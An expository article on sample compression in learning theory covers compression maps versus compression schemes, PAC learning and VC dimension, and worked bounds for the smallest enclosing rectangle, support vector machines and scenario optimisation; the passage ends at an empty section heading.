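# Sample compression as a guarantee of generalisation: compression maps, compression schemes and scenario optimisation

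## Learning and deciding from random samples

A procedure that computes an output from random data has the property of sample compression if a few of the data points are enough to rebuild the output it computed from all of them. If a handful of points out of a thousand determine the output, and the output fits the rest, then it will probably fit the next point, and a short calculation bounds the probability that it does not. This guarantee holds whatever process generates the points. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the idea to machine learning theory in an unpublished 1986 manuscript, and Floyd and Warmuth (1995), in *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, related it to the older theory of what an algorithm can learn. Engineers who optimise under uncertainty derived guarantees of the same form in a different way. Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros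 (2014), in *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization*, showed that the engineers' problem can be restated as a learning problem.

### Samples and risk

An algorithm takes N samples, drawn independently from a probability distribution P, and returns an output. The user does not know P and assumes nothing about its shape, but can check whether any given output fits any given sample or fails on it. A classifier, for instance, fails on an example when it predicts the wrong label.

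The *risk* of an output is the probability, under P, that it fails on a fresh sample. *Learning by Compression* (Garatti and Campi, 2026) defines risk just as generally. A hypothesis is either "appropriate" for an example or not, and its risk is the probability that it is inappropriate for a new one. An output is *consistent* if it fits every sample used to produce it, and an algorithm is consistent if all its outputs are.

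Risk is easy to judge when the output is chosen before anyone looks at the data. If such an output has risk above 0.01, the probability that it fits 1000 independent samples is below 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, so fitting all 1000 is strong evidence of low risk. This reasoning fails when the algorithm uses the samples to choose its output, because it may have picked that output from a huge number of candidates precisely for fitting those samples. As Garatti and Campi point out, the event "the output fails" then depends on the output, which is itself a random object built from the data. Estimating the probability of such an event is much harder than estimating the probability of a fixed one.

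### Classifying points and satisfying constraints

In classification, a sample is a point together with its label, 0 or 1. A *concept* is a set of points, and the true concept is the set of all points whose correct label is 1. A *concept class* is a collection of concepts that we hope includes the true one. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) use the concept "medium build", which they define for men as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". Plotted with weight on one axis and height on the other, this concept is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, and the set of all such rectangles is a natural concept class. The algorithm receives the weights, heights and labels of some randomly chosen men and must return a region close to the true one.

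A labelled sample is *realisable* if at least one concept in the class labels every point in the sample correctly. For example, if the class consists of intervals on the number line, the points 1, 2 and 3 with labels 0, 1, 1 form a realisable sample. The same points with labels 1, 0, 1 do not, because any interval that contains 1 and 3 also contains 2.

Choosing a decision looks like a different kind of task. In the notation of Berger and Jungers (2025), in *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms*, there is a set X of possible decisions, and a constraint z is a subset of X, the decisions that z permits. A decision x satisfies z if x belongs to z and violates it otherwise. Constraints come at random from P, and the *violation probability* of x is

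V(x) = P{z : x ∉ z}.

Suppose a town has to choose the height of a flood wall. Each year's flood rules out every height below its crest, and the violation probability of a given wall is the chance that the flood in a new year goes over the top. No affordable wall may be high enough for every conceivable flood. So the town builds the lowest wall that would have held back all N floods on record, and hopes that the violation probability is small. (An optimisation problem with sampled constraints of this sort is a *scenario program*.)

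Violation probability is the risk of a classifier, because each decision classifies constraints as satisfied or violated. Margellos and colleagues take the set of *all* constraints as the true concept, so "satisfied" (label 1) is the correct label for every sample. The classifier's error is then exactly the decision's violation probability, and an algorithm is consistent if its decision satisfies every sampled constraint. Unusually for a learning problem, the correct labelling is known from the start, but there may be no decision that achieves it, or such a decision may be too hard to find or have an unacceptable objective value.

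### Probably approximately correct

A useful guarantee has to allow for unlucky samples and for small errors. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) imagine a newcomer to an island where 70% of the papayas are tasty, who happens to taste only bad ones and decides that no papaya is worth buying. Such a sample is unlikely but possible, so the guarantee may fail with probability up to δ, the *failure probability*. Even a representative sample is finite and misses some fine detail of P, so the guarantee also allows a small risk, up to a *tolerance* ε.

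An algorithm is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, if for every ε and every δ between 0 and 1 there is a sample size N₀ such that, for every distribution P and every N ≥ N₀,

Pr[risk of the output > ε] ≤ δ,

where the probability is over the N samples. The order of the quantifiers carries most of the weight. N₀ may depend on ε and δ, but it has to be the same for all distributions, so no adversary can defeat the guarantee by choosing an awkward P after seeing the sample size.

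In classification, the term usually applies to a concept class, which is PAC learnable if some algorithm meets this demand whichever concept in the class is the true one. For decisions, Berger and Jungers apply the term to the algorithm itself. This is stricter, because a bad algorithm cannot be replaced with a better one.

The model goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which allowed the distribution to be arbitrary and required the learning algorithm to produce, with high probability, a program that is almost always right. Valiant also required the algorithm to run in polynomial time. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David separate this computational requirement from the statistical one, and only the statistical one matters for compression guarantees.

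Valiant's own illustration is an urn with a very large number of marbles of S different types. Valiant proves that 200(S + ln 100) draws are enough to be 99% sure of having seen types that make up at least 99% of the urn. For ten types that comes to 2,921 draws, whether the types are equally common or one of them makes up nearly the whole urn. The bound doesn't depend on the frequencies because, as long as the missing types make up at least 1% of the urn, each further draw has at least a 1% chance of turning up a new type, and this can happen at most S times. But if every marble is of its own type, a small sample reveals almost nothing about the rest.

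### The learner that memorises

A learner can be consistent with its sample and still have high risk, however large the sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show this with a learner that stores its sample. Their points fall uniformly over a square of area 2, and the true label is 1 inside a smaller square of area 1 within it and 0 elsewhere. The learner returns the stored label for any point in its sample and 0 for any other point, so it makes no errors on the sample. But a new point matches a stored one with probability zero, so the learner labels new points 0 and is wrong on half of them. Its risk is therefore 1/2 for any sample size.

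For any sample, there is a polynomial that is non-negative at exactly the points where the memorising learner answers 1 (the proof is left as an exercise). Someone who fits polynomials without limiting their degree could therefore arrive at the same predictor without meaning to memorise the sample, even if nobody would choose to use a lookup table.

The failure can be even worse for decisions. Suppose the task is to choose a region of the plane that will contain new points drawn from P, and the algorithm returns only the set of N sampled points. This region satisfies every sampled constraint, but if P has a density, a new point falls outside it with probability one.

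### The smallest rectangle around N points

A much better region is the smallest axis-parallel rectangle that contains all the sampled points. We draw N = 1000 points (u₁, v₁), …, (u_N, v_N) from an unknown distribution on the plane and set the failure probability to δ = 0.01. We write the rectangle as [a₁, b₁] × [a₂, b₂].

As a learned region, this rectangle is the output of the algorithm that Blumer and colleagues propose for "medium build". The algorithm records the smallest and largest value of each coordinate among the points with label 1, and predicts label 1 inside those limits. It ignores any points with label 0, which is safe because its rectangle always lies inside the true one and so can err only by excluding points that belong to the true one. Here all 1000 points have label 1. The rectangle is consistent by construction, and its risk is the probability that a fresh point lands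 outside it.

As a decision, the rectangle solves an optimisation problem with four variables:

minimise (b₁ − a₁) + (b₂ − a₂)

subject to a₁ ≤ u_i ≤ b₁ and a₂ ≤ v_i ≤ b₂ for i = 1, …, N.

Margellos and colleagues write the same program for any number of dimensions. Each sampled point is a constraint that permits only the rectangles containing it, and the violation probability is again the probability that a fresh point falls outside the chosen rectangle. Minimising width plus height gives the same rectangle as minimising area, unless the points all lie on one horizontal or vertical line, because minimising either one moves each side inwards until it touches a point. The sum is linear, which makes the program convex, whereas the product of width and height is not a convex function.

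The memorising learner and the rectangle are both consistent, but the rectangle is PAC. Blumer and colleagues prove this with a short argument, which carries over to points anywhere in the plane. Slide a vertical line in from the far left and stop it as soon as the strip up to and including the line has probability at least ε/4. Do the same from the right, from below and from above. Because each line stopped at the first opportunity, the part of the plane strictly beyond it has probability at most ε/4. Now suppose that each of the four strips contains at least one sampled point. Then the rectangle reaches all four lines, everything it leaves out lies strictly beyond one of them, and its risk is at most 4 × ε/4 = ε. All N points miss a given strip with probability at most (1 − ε/4)^N, so the probability that at least one strip stays empty is at most

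4(1 − ε/4)^N ≤ 4e^(−εN/4).

This is at most δ when N ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ). For ε = δ = 0.01, that means 2,397 points. With 1,000 points and the same δ, the bound on the risk is about 0.024 for every distribution on the plane.

### VC dimension

The strip argument depends on the four sides of the rectangle, and Blumer and colleagues remark that it is unclear how to adapt it to circles, half-planes or tilted rectangles. For these they use the *VC dimension*, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had introduced. A concept class *shatters* a finite set of points if, for every labelling of those points with 0s and 1s, some concept in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets.

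Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David work through several small cases:

- Thresholds on the line, which give label 1 to everything left of a cut, have VC dimension 1. With two points, no threshold can give 0 to the left one and 1 to the right one.
- Intervals have VC dimension 2, because with three points the labelling 1, 0, 1 is out of reach.
- Axis-parallel rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4. Four points in a diamond arrangement can receive all sixteen labellings. Among any five points, choose a leftmost, a rightmost, a lowest and a highest. A rectangle that contains these also contains whatever is left over, so it cannot give label 0 to a leftover point alone.

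In each case the VC dimension equals the number of parameters that describe a concept, but this is not true in general. For example, the family that labels a number t by rounding ½ sin(θt) up to the nearest integer has only one parameter, θ, but its VC dimension is infinite.

The central theorem of the subject, which Blumer and colleagues prove under a mild measurability condition, is that a class of binary classifiers is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. When it is finite, every consistent algorithm that picks its output from the class learns it. An infinite VC dimension prevents learning because, for any sample size N, the class then shatters some set of 2N points. Let P be uniform on that set. N samples leave at least half of the points unseen, and for every labelling of the unseen points, some concept in the class agrees with both that labelling and the sample, so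 the data give no reason to prefer one labelling over another. The memorising learner's class has infinite VC dimension because the regions to which it can give label 1 are the finite sets of points, and the class of finite sets shatters every finite set.

Finite VC dimension is also enough for decisions. Each possible decision induces a classifier of constraints, and Berger and Jungers cite a theorem that a consistent decision algorithm is PAC if the set of these classifiers has finite VC dimension. In the running example, the classifiers are the rectangles, which have VC dimension 4.

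The generality has a price. For a class of VC dimension d, Blumer and colleagues show that a sample size of

max{(4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε)}

suffices for any consistent algorithm that outputs a concept from the class. With d = 4 and ε = δ = 0.01 this is about 33,100 points, nearly fourteen times what the strip argument needs. Part of the gap arises because the VC bound has to cover every consistent way of choosing a rectangle, however perverse, and takes no account of how the algorithm at hand uses its data. The smallest rectangle uses very little of it: four of the thousand points are enough to determine all four sides.

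## Compression maps and compression schemes: what each requires

Four points are enough to determine the smallest rectangle. Someone who has only those points could recover it by rerunning the rectangle algorithm on them, or by applying some other rule that turns four points into a rectangle. Both methods work for rectangles, but for some algorithms rerunning fails while another rule succeeds, so the theory has two definitions of "enough".

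### The kernel

To prove that an algorithm learns, one usually had to show that its hypotheses always fit the sample and then work out the VC dimension of the class they come from. In *Relating Data Compression and Learnability*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1986) wanted to skip a step in this proof. In many standard examples, a fixed number of labelled sample points specified the hypothesis, and Littlestone and Warmuth proved that this property alone is enough to show that the algorithm learns.

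Their set-up consists of two algorithms. The first, κ, takes a sample of labelled points and selects k of them, which they call the *kernel*. The second, ρ, takes the kernel and any point x, and predicts the label of x. The pair has to meet two conditions:

- The kernel is a subsequence of the sample, of length k, and k is the same for all sample sizes.
- Given the kernel, ρ predicts the correct label for every point in the sample, including the points that κ discarded.

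The hypothesis is then the set of all points for which ρ predicts 1.

This differs from compressing a computer file. As Floyd and Warmuth point out, the four points that determine a rectangle are not enough to recover the original sample. One can recover only the labels, and only when given the unlabelled points again. Size is also measured differently, because the size of a kernel is its number of points, and a point may be a real number with infinitely many digits. This gives κ less freedom than it seems to, since κ can only choose among the points in the sample and can't write a message into their digits. Littlestone and Warmuth give the example of intervals [0, c], where c has b binary digits. Describing such an interval directly takes b bits, but a kernel of one point is enough for any b.

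### Two definitions

In the 1986 set-up, κ and ρ together are the algorithm. An engineer, however, usually starts with an algorithm A, such as a solver for an optimisation problem, and wants to know whether a few data points are enough to rebuild its output. Berger and Jungers give two definitions for this case. Let S = (z₁, …, z_N) be a sample of any length, and let κ be a function that selects at most d members of S and keeps their order.

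The function κ is a *compression map* of size d for A if, for every S,

A(κ(S)) = A(S).

The pair (κ, ρ) is a *compression scheme* of size d for A if, for every S,

ρ(κ(S)) = A(S).

ρ is a function from samples of length at most d to outputs, and the same ρ has to work for every S. If ρ could change with S, it could return A(S) whatever the kept samples were. Every compression map gives a compression scheme of the same size, because A, applied to samples of length at most d, can serve as ρ.

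For a given κ, a suitable ρ exists exactly when A gives the same output for any two samples that κ reduces to the same subsample, because ρ can then return that output. *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023) gives an example where this condition fails. The algorithm takes numbers and returns the half-line that ends at the second largest, while κ keeps only the largest. The samples (1, 2, 5) and (1, 4, 5) both reduce to 5, but their half-lines end at 2 and 4, so no ρ can be right for both. If κ keeps the two largest numbers, rerunning the algorithm on them returns the original half-line, and κ is a compression map of size 2.

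An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same output has size 0. Garatti and Campi use this case to recover the ordinary estimate of the probability of a fixed event. The function that keeps the whole sample satisfies both equations for every algorithm but has no finite size, so the definitions restrict algorithms only through the size limit d.

### Rectangles and support vector machines

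For the smallest rectangle around N = 1000 points, let κ keep a leftmost, a rightmost, a lowest and a highest point, choosing the earliest in the sample if there is a tie. The smallest rectangle around these points is the same as the one around all 1000, so κ is a compression map of size 4. It keeps fewer than four points if one of them is extreme in two directions, for example at a corner of the rectangle.

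No compression map of size 3 exists. If four different points each touch one side, and no other point touches any side, dropping any of the four lets a side move inwards.

A counting argument shows that no choice of ρ works with only three points. If we put 100 points on each of the four half-axes, at distances 1, 2, …, 100 from the origin, then choosing one point from each half-axis gives 100⁴ = 100 million samples, no two of which have the same smallest rectangle. A scheme of size 3 would have to rebuild each of these rectangles from a sequence of at most three of the 400 points. There are only about 64 million such sequences, so the scheme could not rebuild every rectangle.

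The *support vector machine* is a standard method for separating two groups of labelled points with a line, or with a hyperplane in higher dimensions. In the simplest version, which Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, define for data that a hyperplane can separate, the labels are −1 and 1. The algorithm chooses a vector w of length 1 and a number b that maximise

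min y(w·x + b) over all examples (x, y) in the sample,

which is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest example. In one dimension, suppose the points 0, 1 and 2 have label −1, and the points 6, 7 and 9 have label 1. The algorithm cuts the line at 4, halfway across the gap. Running it again on 2 and 6 alone also gives 4.

The examples nearest to the hyperplane are the *support vectors*. Any number of points can lie at that same distance, but a few always suffice to determine the hyperplane. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, treat the support vector machine in n dimensions as a compression scheme of size n + 1. Rerunning the machine on the selected support vectors gives the same hyperplane, so the selection is also a compression map.

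Real data often can't be separated. Campi and Garatti therefore analyse the usual "soft" version, which allows exceptions at a price. Written for ordinary vectors, it minimises

‖w‖² + c(ξ₁ + … + ξ_N)

subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every i, where c is a fixed positive constant. Each ξ_i measures how far example i falls short of the required distance. Their κ keeps every example with ξ_i > 0. From the examples that meet the requirement exactly, it adds a smallest group that is enough to reproduce w and b. The discarded examples add nothing to the sum, and the solution does not rely on their constraints to hold it in place, so rerunning the machine on the kept examples gives the same w and b.

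The optimal b isn't always unique, so the equation A(κ(S)) = A(S) has no definite meaning until the algorithm has a rule for ties. Campi and Garatti choose the b with the smallest absolute value. A more serious problem is that the number of examples with ξ_i > 0 may grow in proportion to N, for instance when the two groups overlap, so this κ has no fixed size d even though the soft support vector machine satisfies the equation for a compression map.

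### An algorithm with a scheme but no map

In an example from Berger and Jungers, the possible decisions are the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, …, and each sampled constraint excludes one number. The algorithm A returns the smallest number that no sample excludes. If the samples exclude 4, 0, 1, 7, 1 and 2, it returns 3. The risk of this decision is the probability that a new sample excludes 3.

This algorithm is PAC because it is consistent by construction and the VC dimension is 1. The dimension is no higher because each decision violates only one of the possible constraints, and shattering two constraints would require a decision that violates both.

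Nevertheless, A has no compression map of any finite size. Suppose κ were a compression map of size d, and let S consist of d + 1 samples, each excluding a different one of the numbers 0, 1, …, d. Then A(S) = d + 1. But κ keeps at most d of these samples, so it drops at least one, say the sample that excludes j. No kept sample excludes j, so A(κ(S)) ≤ j ≤ d, which contradicts A(κ(S)) = A(S).

With a free choice of ρ, a single sample is enough. Let m = A(S), and define κ as follows:

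- If m ≥ 1, then S contains a sample that excludes m − 1, because otherwise A would have returned m − 1 or something smaller. Let κ keep the first such sample.
- If m = 0, let κ keep nothing.

Let ρ map a sample that excludes a to a + 1, and the empty sample to 0. Then ρ(κ(S)) = (m − 1) + 1 = m if m ≥ 1, and ρ(κ(S)) = 0 = m if m = 0. So ρ(κ(S)) = A(S) for samples of every length, and (κ, ρ) is a compression scheme of size 1. Size 0 is impossible because ρ would then have only one output.

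In the numerical example, κ keeps the sample that excludes 2. Applying A to this sample gives 0, since the sample by itself excludes only 2. Applying ρ gives 3. The rule ρ does better because it uses the fact that κ would have kept this sample only if other samples excluded 0 and 1, and none excluded 3.

The same trick counts as cheating in the theory of teaching, where a teacher picks examples from which a student must identify a concept. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (Moran, Shpilka and colleagues, 2015) describes attempts in that theory to rule out "collusion", in which teacher and student agree in advance on an unnatural code. The definition of a compression scheme doesn't forbid collusion, and the bound on risk holds without such a rule because it relies only on ρ being the same for all samples and on κ keeping few examples.

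But the freedom to choose ρ does have a cost. The sharpest bounds apply to *preferent* compression, in which κ selects the same subsample T from every set lying between T and the full sample. Campi and Garatti show that κ(κ(S)) = κ(S) in this case, and hence

A(κ(S)) = ρ(κ(κ(S))) = ρ(κ(S)) = A(S).

Every preferent scheme is therefore a compression map, so the smallest-number algorithm has no preferent scheme of finite size. The scheme of size 1 is not preferent because κ keeps the sample that excludes 2 when given all six samples, but keeps nothing when given that sample alone. Keeping one sample for each of the numbers 0, …, m − 1 would be preferent, but the number of kept samples would have no limit.

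For some PAC decision algorithms, as Berger and Jungers also prove, even a free choice of ρ isn't enough, and no compression scheme exists.

### Schemes for a class of concepts

A scheme for an algorithm must reproduce the algorithm's exact output. The 1986 conditions are weaker because they concern a concept class rather than an algorithm. They apply only to realisable samples, and they allow any hypothesis that labels the whole sample correctly, whatever it predicts elsewhere. The hypothesis may lie outside the class. *Labeled compression schemes for extremal classes* (2015) calls a scheme *proper* if its hypotheses always belong to the class.

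Floyd and Warmuth give a scheme for the class of unions of at most n intervals on the line. Their κ scans the sample from left to right and keeps the first point labelled 1, then the next point labelled 0, and so on in alternation, for at most 2n points in total. Their ρ builds a hypothesis that switches to 1 at each kept point labelled 1 and back to 0 at each kept point labelled 0. The hypothesis is consistent with the sample, as a class scheme requires, although the true intervals may well begin and end elsewhere in the gaps between sample points.

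If an algorithm A is consistent on every realisable sample, then a scheme for A is also a scheme for the class. A class scheme (κ, ρ) is a scheme for the algorithm that applies κ and then ρ, but it needn't be one for any other algorithm that learns the same class. For half-planes, Littlestone and Warmuth cite an unpublished algorithm by Blumer and Littlestone with a kernel of two points. The support vector machine also learns half-planes, but recovering its output by rerunning it may require three points. If (−1, 0) and (1, 0) have label 1 and (0, −2) has label −1, the machine returns a horizontal line, and dropping either of the first two points tilts the line.

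A class can have a small compression scheme even when one of its consistent learners has no scheme of any size. Thresholds on the line have a class scheme of size 1, which keeps the rightmost point with label 1 (or nothing, if there is no such point). One consistent learner for this class finds the rightmost point p with label 1 and the leftmost point q with label 0, and puts its threshold at p + f(q − p), where f is the fraction of the sample with label 1. If the sample consists of copies of two examples, the point 0 with label 1 and the point 1 with label 0, the threshold is f, which can be any rational number strictly between 0 and 1. For any d, there are only finitely many sequences of at most d such examples, so no ρ can produce all these thresholds, and the learner has no compression scheme of size d.

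### Side information, order and labels

Littlestone and Warmuth also describe an extended scheme, in which κ outputs an element of a finite set Q along with the kernel, and ρ takes both as input. They use it to learn unions of n rectangles. Each rectangle needs four points, but ρ also needs information about which of the 4n points belong together. The kernel has to stay in the order of the sample, so the points can't be sorted by rectangle. Instead, the element of Q specifies one of the (4n)! permutations of the points. With two rectangles there are 40,320 permutations, which require 16 bits. Six bits would be enough, because there are only 35 ways to split eight points into two groups of four, and the order within a group doesn't affect its rectangle.

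Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff's *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2015) uses side information in much the same way. κ keeps the union of several small subsets of the sample. ρ uses the side information to identify which points belong to which subset, builds one hypothesis from each subset, and takes a majority vote.

Side information can also deal with exceptions. Suppose ρ may mislabel up to l points of the sample. Littlestone and Warmuth add these points to the kernel and use a bit string to mark which k points belonged to the original kernel. With k = 4 and l = 2, there are 15 possible markings, so four bits are enough.

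The set Q has to be finite, because otherwise κ could put the whole output into the side information and keep no samples. Authors treat side information differently. Moran and colleagues define the size of a scheme as k + log|Q|, which counts samples and bits together. *High-arity Sample Compression* (2026), where a label can belong to a group of several points, calls the side information a "header" and counts its bits separately from the kept samples. Berger and Jungers leave side information out for simplicity and note that their results extend to it directly. A compression map cannot use side information, because A accepts only samples.

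Definitions also differ on whether the kept samples have an order. Littlestone and Warmuth use a sequence, as do Berger and Jungers. Floyd and Warmuth use a set, and Campi and Garatti use a multiset, which ignores order but counts repetitions. Order doesn't matter for the smallest rectangle, but it does for the perceptron, an older method of separating labelled points that Hanneke and Kontorovich also study. The perceptron goes through the examples in turn and adjusts its hyperplane after each mistake, so the same examples in a different order can lead to a different hyperplane. A definition based on sets or multisets cannot describe such an algorithm unless the order is fixed first. If κ could rearrange k different kept samples, however, it could use their order to encode one of k! messages. Requiring κ to keep the original order prevents this hidden form of side information.

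A scheme for a concept class may be labelled or unlabelled. In a labelled scheme, ρ receives the kept points with their labels, and in an unlabelled scheme it receives only the points. *Measurability Aspects of the Compactness Theorem for Sample Compression Schemes* (2012) proves that an unlabelled scheme of size d gives a labelled scheme of size d, since ρ can ignore the labels.

Removing the labels from a labelled scheme can break it. To learn a single interval, Moran and colleagues keep the leftmost and rightmost points with label 1, or one point with label 0 if no point has label 1. Without labels, a single kept point could mean either an interval that contains just this point or an empty one. Keeping nothing when no point has label 1 removes the ambiguity. For unions of intervals, the labels in the scheme of Floyd and Warmuth are redundant, because the kept points alternate between 1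 and 0 from left to right, starting with 1. In decision problems, labels add no information because every sampled constraint has the same label, "satisfied".

### Two meanings of "compression map"

The literature uses "compression map" in two senses. In their first definition, Berger and Jungers use it for a κ such that rerunning A on the kept samples gives the original output. In their next definition, of a compression scheme, they call κ a compression map without requiring this.

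"Compression map" is often used in the weaker sense. *Labeled compression schemes for extremal classes*, *High-arity Sample Compression* and Moran and colleagues all pair a "compression map" with a separate "reconstruction map". Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) do the same in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*. They then leave the reconstruction map aside, because their theorem concerns only how often a fresh sample changes the selection. Campi and Garatti, like Floyd and Warmuth, avoid the ambiguity by calling κ a "compression function".

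"Compression scheme" is also ambiguous. Garatti and Campi trace their definition, in which ρ must reproduce the output of a given algorithm, to the 1986 manuscript, but the manuscript requires only correct labels on the sample. It is therefore safer to rely on the equation a paper requires than on its terminology. If the equation is ρ(κ(S)) = A(S), rerunning the algorithm on the kept samples may give a different output, as it does for the smallest unexcluded number.

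## Why reconstruction from a few samples bounds the risk

The smallest rectangle around 1000 points contains all of them by construction, so its perfect fit is not by itself evidence that its risk is low. But four of the points determine the rectangle. If their positions in the sample had been fixed in advance, say as the first four draws, the other 996 points would be an independent test of the resulting rectangle. The algorithm instead picks the positions after seeing every point, so the proof must allow for every possible choice of four. This weakens the bound only modestly, because as the number of points N grows, the chance that a high-risk rectangle passes the test shrinks much faster than the number of choices grows.

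### The theorem and its proof

Let A be a consistent algorithm with a compression scheme (κ, ρ) of size d, and let S consist of N > d independent samples from any distribution P. Then for every ε between 0 and 1,

Pr[risk of A(S) > ε] ≤ Σ C(N, i)(1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, d,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of N. Littlestone and Warmuth proved this for a κ that always keeps exactly d samples, in which case the last term, C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d), is enough. The last term dominates anyway when d is small. For the rectangle, the others add less than half a percent to it.

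Suppose first that κ always keeps exactly d samples. Choose a set T of d positions without looking at the data, and let h_T be the output that ρ builds from the samples at those positions. This output exists for every T, even if κ never selects T.

Now generate the sample in two stages. The first stage draws the d samples at the positions in T. Since ρ is a fixed function, these samples settle h_T completely. The second stage draws the other N − d samples, which are independent of the first d and therefore of h_T. If h_T has risk above ε, each of them fits it with probability less than 1 − ε, and all of them fit it with probability less than (1 − ε)^(N−d). Let B_T be the event that h_T has risk above ε and nevertheless fits every sample outside T. Whatever the first stage produced, the second stage completes B_T with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−d), so

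Pr[B_T] ≤ (1 − ε)^(N−d).

(The formal version reorders the samples and integrates over the first d of them, which requires ρ to be measurable.)

The argument so far does not depend on κ. Suppose A(S) has risk above ε, and let T* be the set of positions κ selected. Then h_T* = ρ(κ(S)) = A(S), and because A is consistent, h_T* fits all the samples outside T*. So the event B_T* has occurred.

We cannot apply the inequality directly to T*, because T* depends on the data. Once we know that κ selected these four points for the rectangle, we know that the other 996 lie inside it, so they no longer provide an independent test of it. But T* is one of only C(N, d) possible sets, and A(S) can have risk above ε only if at least one of the events B_T occurs. The probability of that is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is at most C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d). If κ may keep fewer than d samples, the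 same argument applies to sets of i positions for each i up to d, and adding the resulting bounds gives the theorem.

For fixed d and ε, the number of sets grows like a power of N while (1 − ε)^N falls exponentially, so the bound tends to zero. The bound doesn't involve P, so A is PAC. Berger and Jungers state the result in this form for decision algorithms.

The proof does not involve rerunning A, so compression maps and compression schemes get the same guarantee here. In a compression map, ρ is A applied to short samples, which is one of many possible fixed functions. The algorithm that returns the smallest unexcluded number has no compression map of any finite size, but it has a scheme of size 1. With N = 1000 and δ = 0.01, the theorem bounds its risk by 0.0115.

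The proof also does not depend on how κ chooses the samples, so Floyd and Warmuth state the theorem without κ. Their version bounds the probability that the data contain *any* subset of at most d samples from which ρ builds a consistent output with risk above ε. A user can therefore search for a small subset by trial and error, or try several selection rules and take the most convenient result, without weakening the guarantee. But the size limit and ρ must be fixed before the data arrive.

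### What fails without each hypothesis

The second stage of the proof multiplies N − d probabilities, which requires independent samples. Suppose the data consist of one point drawn from a continuous distribution on the plane and copied 1000 times. The smallest rectangle containing them is that single point. It fits all 1000 samples, but a fresh point falls outside it with probability one.

If ρ could depend on the whole sample, the first stage would no longer determine h_T. For example, an algorithm that returns just the finite set of sampled points would have a "scheme" of size 0, in which κ keeps nothing and ρ returns the set. The theorem would then bound its risk by 0.0046 for N = 1000 and δ = 0.01, although its actual risk is 1 whenever P has a density. However, ρ can be chosen after seeing the data if it comes from a list of K reconstruction functions fixed in advance. There are then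 K times as many outputs to cover, so the bound on the failure probability grows by a factor of K.

The same algorithm does have a legitimate reconstruction rule if κ keeps all N samples, but then no samples are left for the test, so the exponent is zero and the bound is useless. The number of kept samples therefore has to be limited. With N = 1000 and δ = 0.01, the bound on the risk is 0.057 for 10 kept samples, 0.19 for 50 and 0.30 for 100.

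Littlestone and Warmuth let the limit on the kernel's size grow like N^α for any α < 1, because the exponential factor in the bound still shrinks faster than the number of possible kernels grows. They apply this to unions of rectangles. Finding the smallest number of rectangles that fits a sample is computationally hard, but a fast approximation uses about n log N rectangles when n would suffice, and so keeps about 4n log N points. Growth in proportion to N is too fast for the bound to tend to zero. If κ always keeps a tenth of the sample, as it might for a soft support vector machine on overlapping data, the bound stays at about 0.30 however large N becomes.

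The bound relies on consistency, as well as a small compression scheme, to make high risk unlikely. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same unit square has a scheme of size 0, but nearly all of the distribution may lie outside the square. As Littlestone and Warmuth point out, the proof uses consistency only for the samples that κ discards, so the bound still holds if the output fails on some of the kept samples.

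The bound requires no assumption about the set of possible outputs, which may have infinite VC dimension. Graepel, Herbrich and Shawe-Taylor (2005), in *PAC-Bayesian Compression Bounds on the Prediction Error of Learning Algorithms for Classification*, count this as a main advantage over VC theory, which usually needs a class of classifiers fixed before the data arrive. Many practical methods have no such class, since they build their classifiers from the training points.

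### Solving for the risk and for the sample size

To get a guarantee in the usual form, set the bound equal to δ and solve for ε. The number of sets of at most d positions is at most (eN/d)^d for d ≥ 1, and (1 − ε)^(N−d) is at most e^(−ε(N−d)). So with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk ≤ [d ln(eN/d) + ln(1/δ)] / (N − d).

For the rectangle, with d = 4, N = 1000 and δ = 0.01, this gives 0.031. Using the exact count gives a slightly smaller bound. There are C(1000, 4) = 41,417,124,750 ways to choose the positions, and the natural logarithm of this number is 24.45. Adding ln 100 = 4.61 and dividing by 996 gives 0.0292. Keeping (1 − ε)^996 instead of its exponential approximation lowers this to 0.0287. So, with at least 99% confidence, the probability that a fresh point falls outside the rectangle is at most about 0.029.

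Most of this bound comes from the choice of positions. If someone had fixed the four positions in advance and the other 996 points had fallen inside the rectangle, the bound would be 0.0046. The strip argument, which uses the geometry of rectangles, gives 0.024. The compression theorem comes close to that using only one geometric fact, that four points are enough to reconstruct the rectangle.

Solving for N is more awkward, because N appears both inside and outside the logarithm. The condition to satisfy is

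ε(N − d) ≥ d + d ln(N/d) + ln(1/δ).

Floyd and Warmuth replace ln N with a straight line that lies above it. For every α > 0, ln N ≤ αN − ln α − 1. Setting α = βε/d, where β is any number strictly between 0 and 1, and collecting the terms in N gives the sample-size formula

N ≥ [1/(1 − β)] · [(1/ε) ln(1/δ) + d + (d/ε) ln(1/(βε))].

With ε = δ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the formula requires 3,587 points for the rectangle. Solving the theorem's exact bound for N numerically lowers this to 3,380. The formula in the 1986 manuscript requires about 11,800 points and grows like d log d, whereas the later formula is linear in d. The VC bound for the same task requires about 33,100 points.

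This assumes a limit on the size of the compression set that is known in advance. When there isn't one, Graepel and colleagues divide the failure probability δ equally among the N possible sizes, apply the theorem to each size with δ/N, and use the result for the size that occurred. This adds ln N to the numerator. If a user learned only from the data that four points were enough, the bound would be 0.036 instead of 0.029.

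### Side information and Occam's razor

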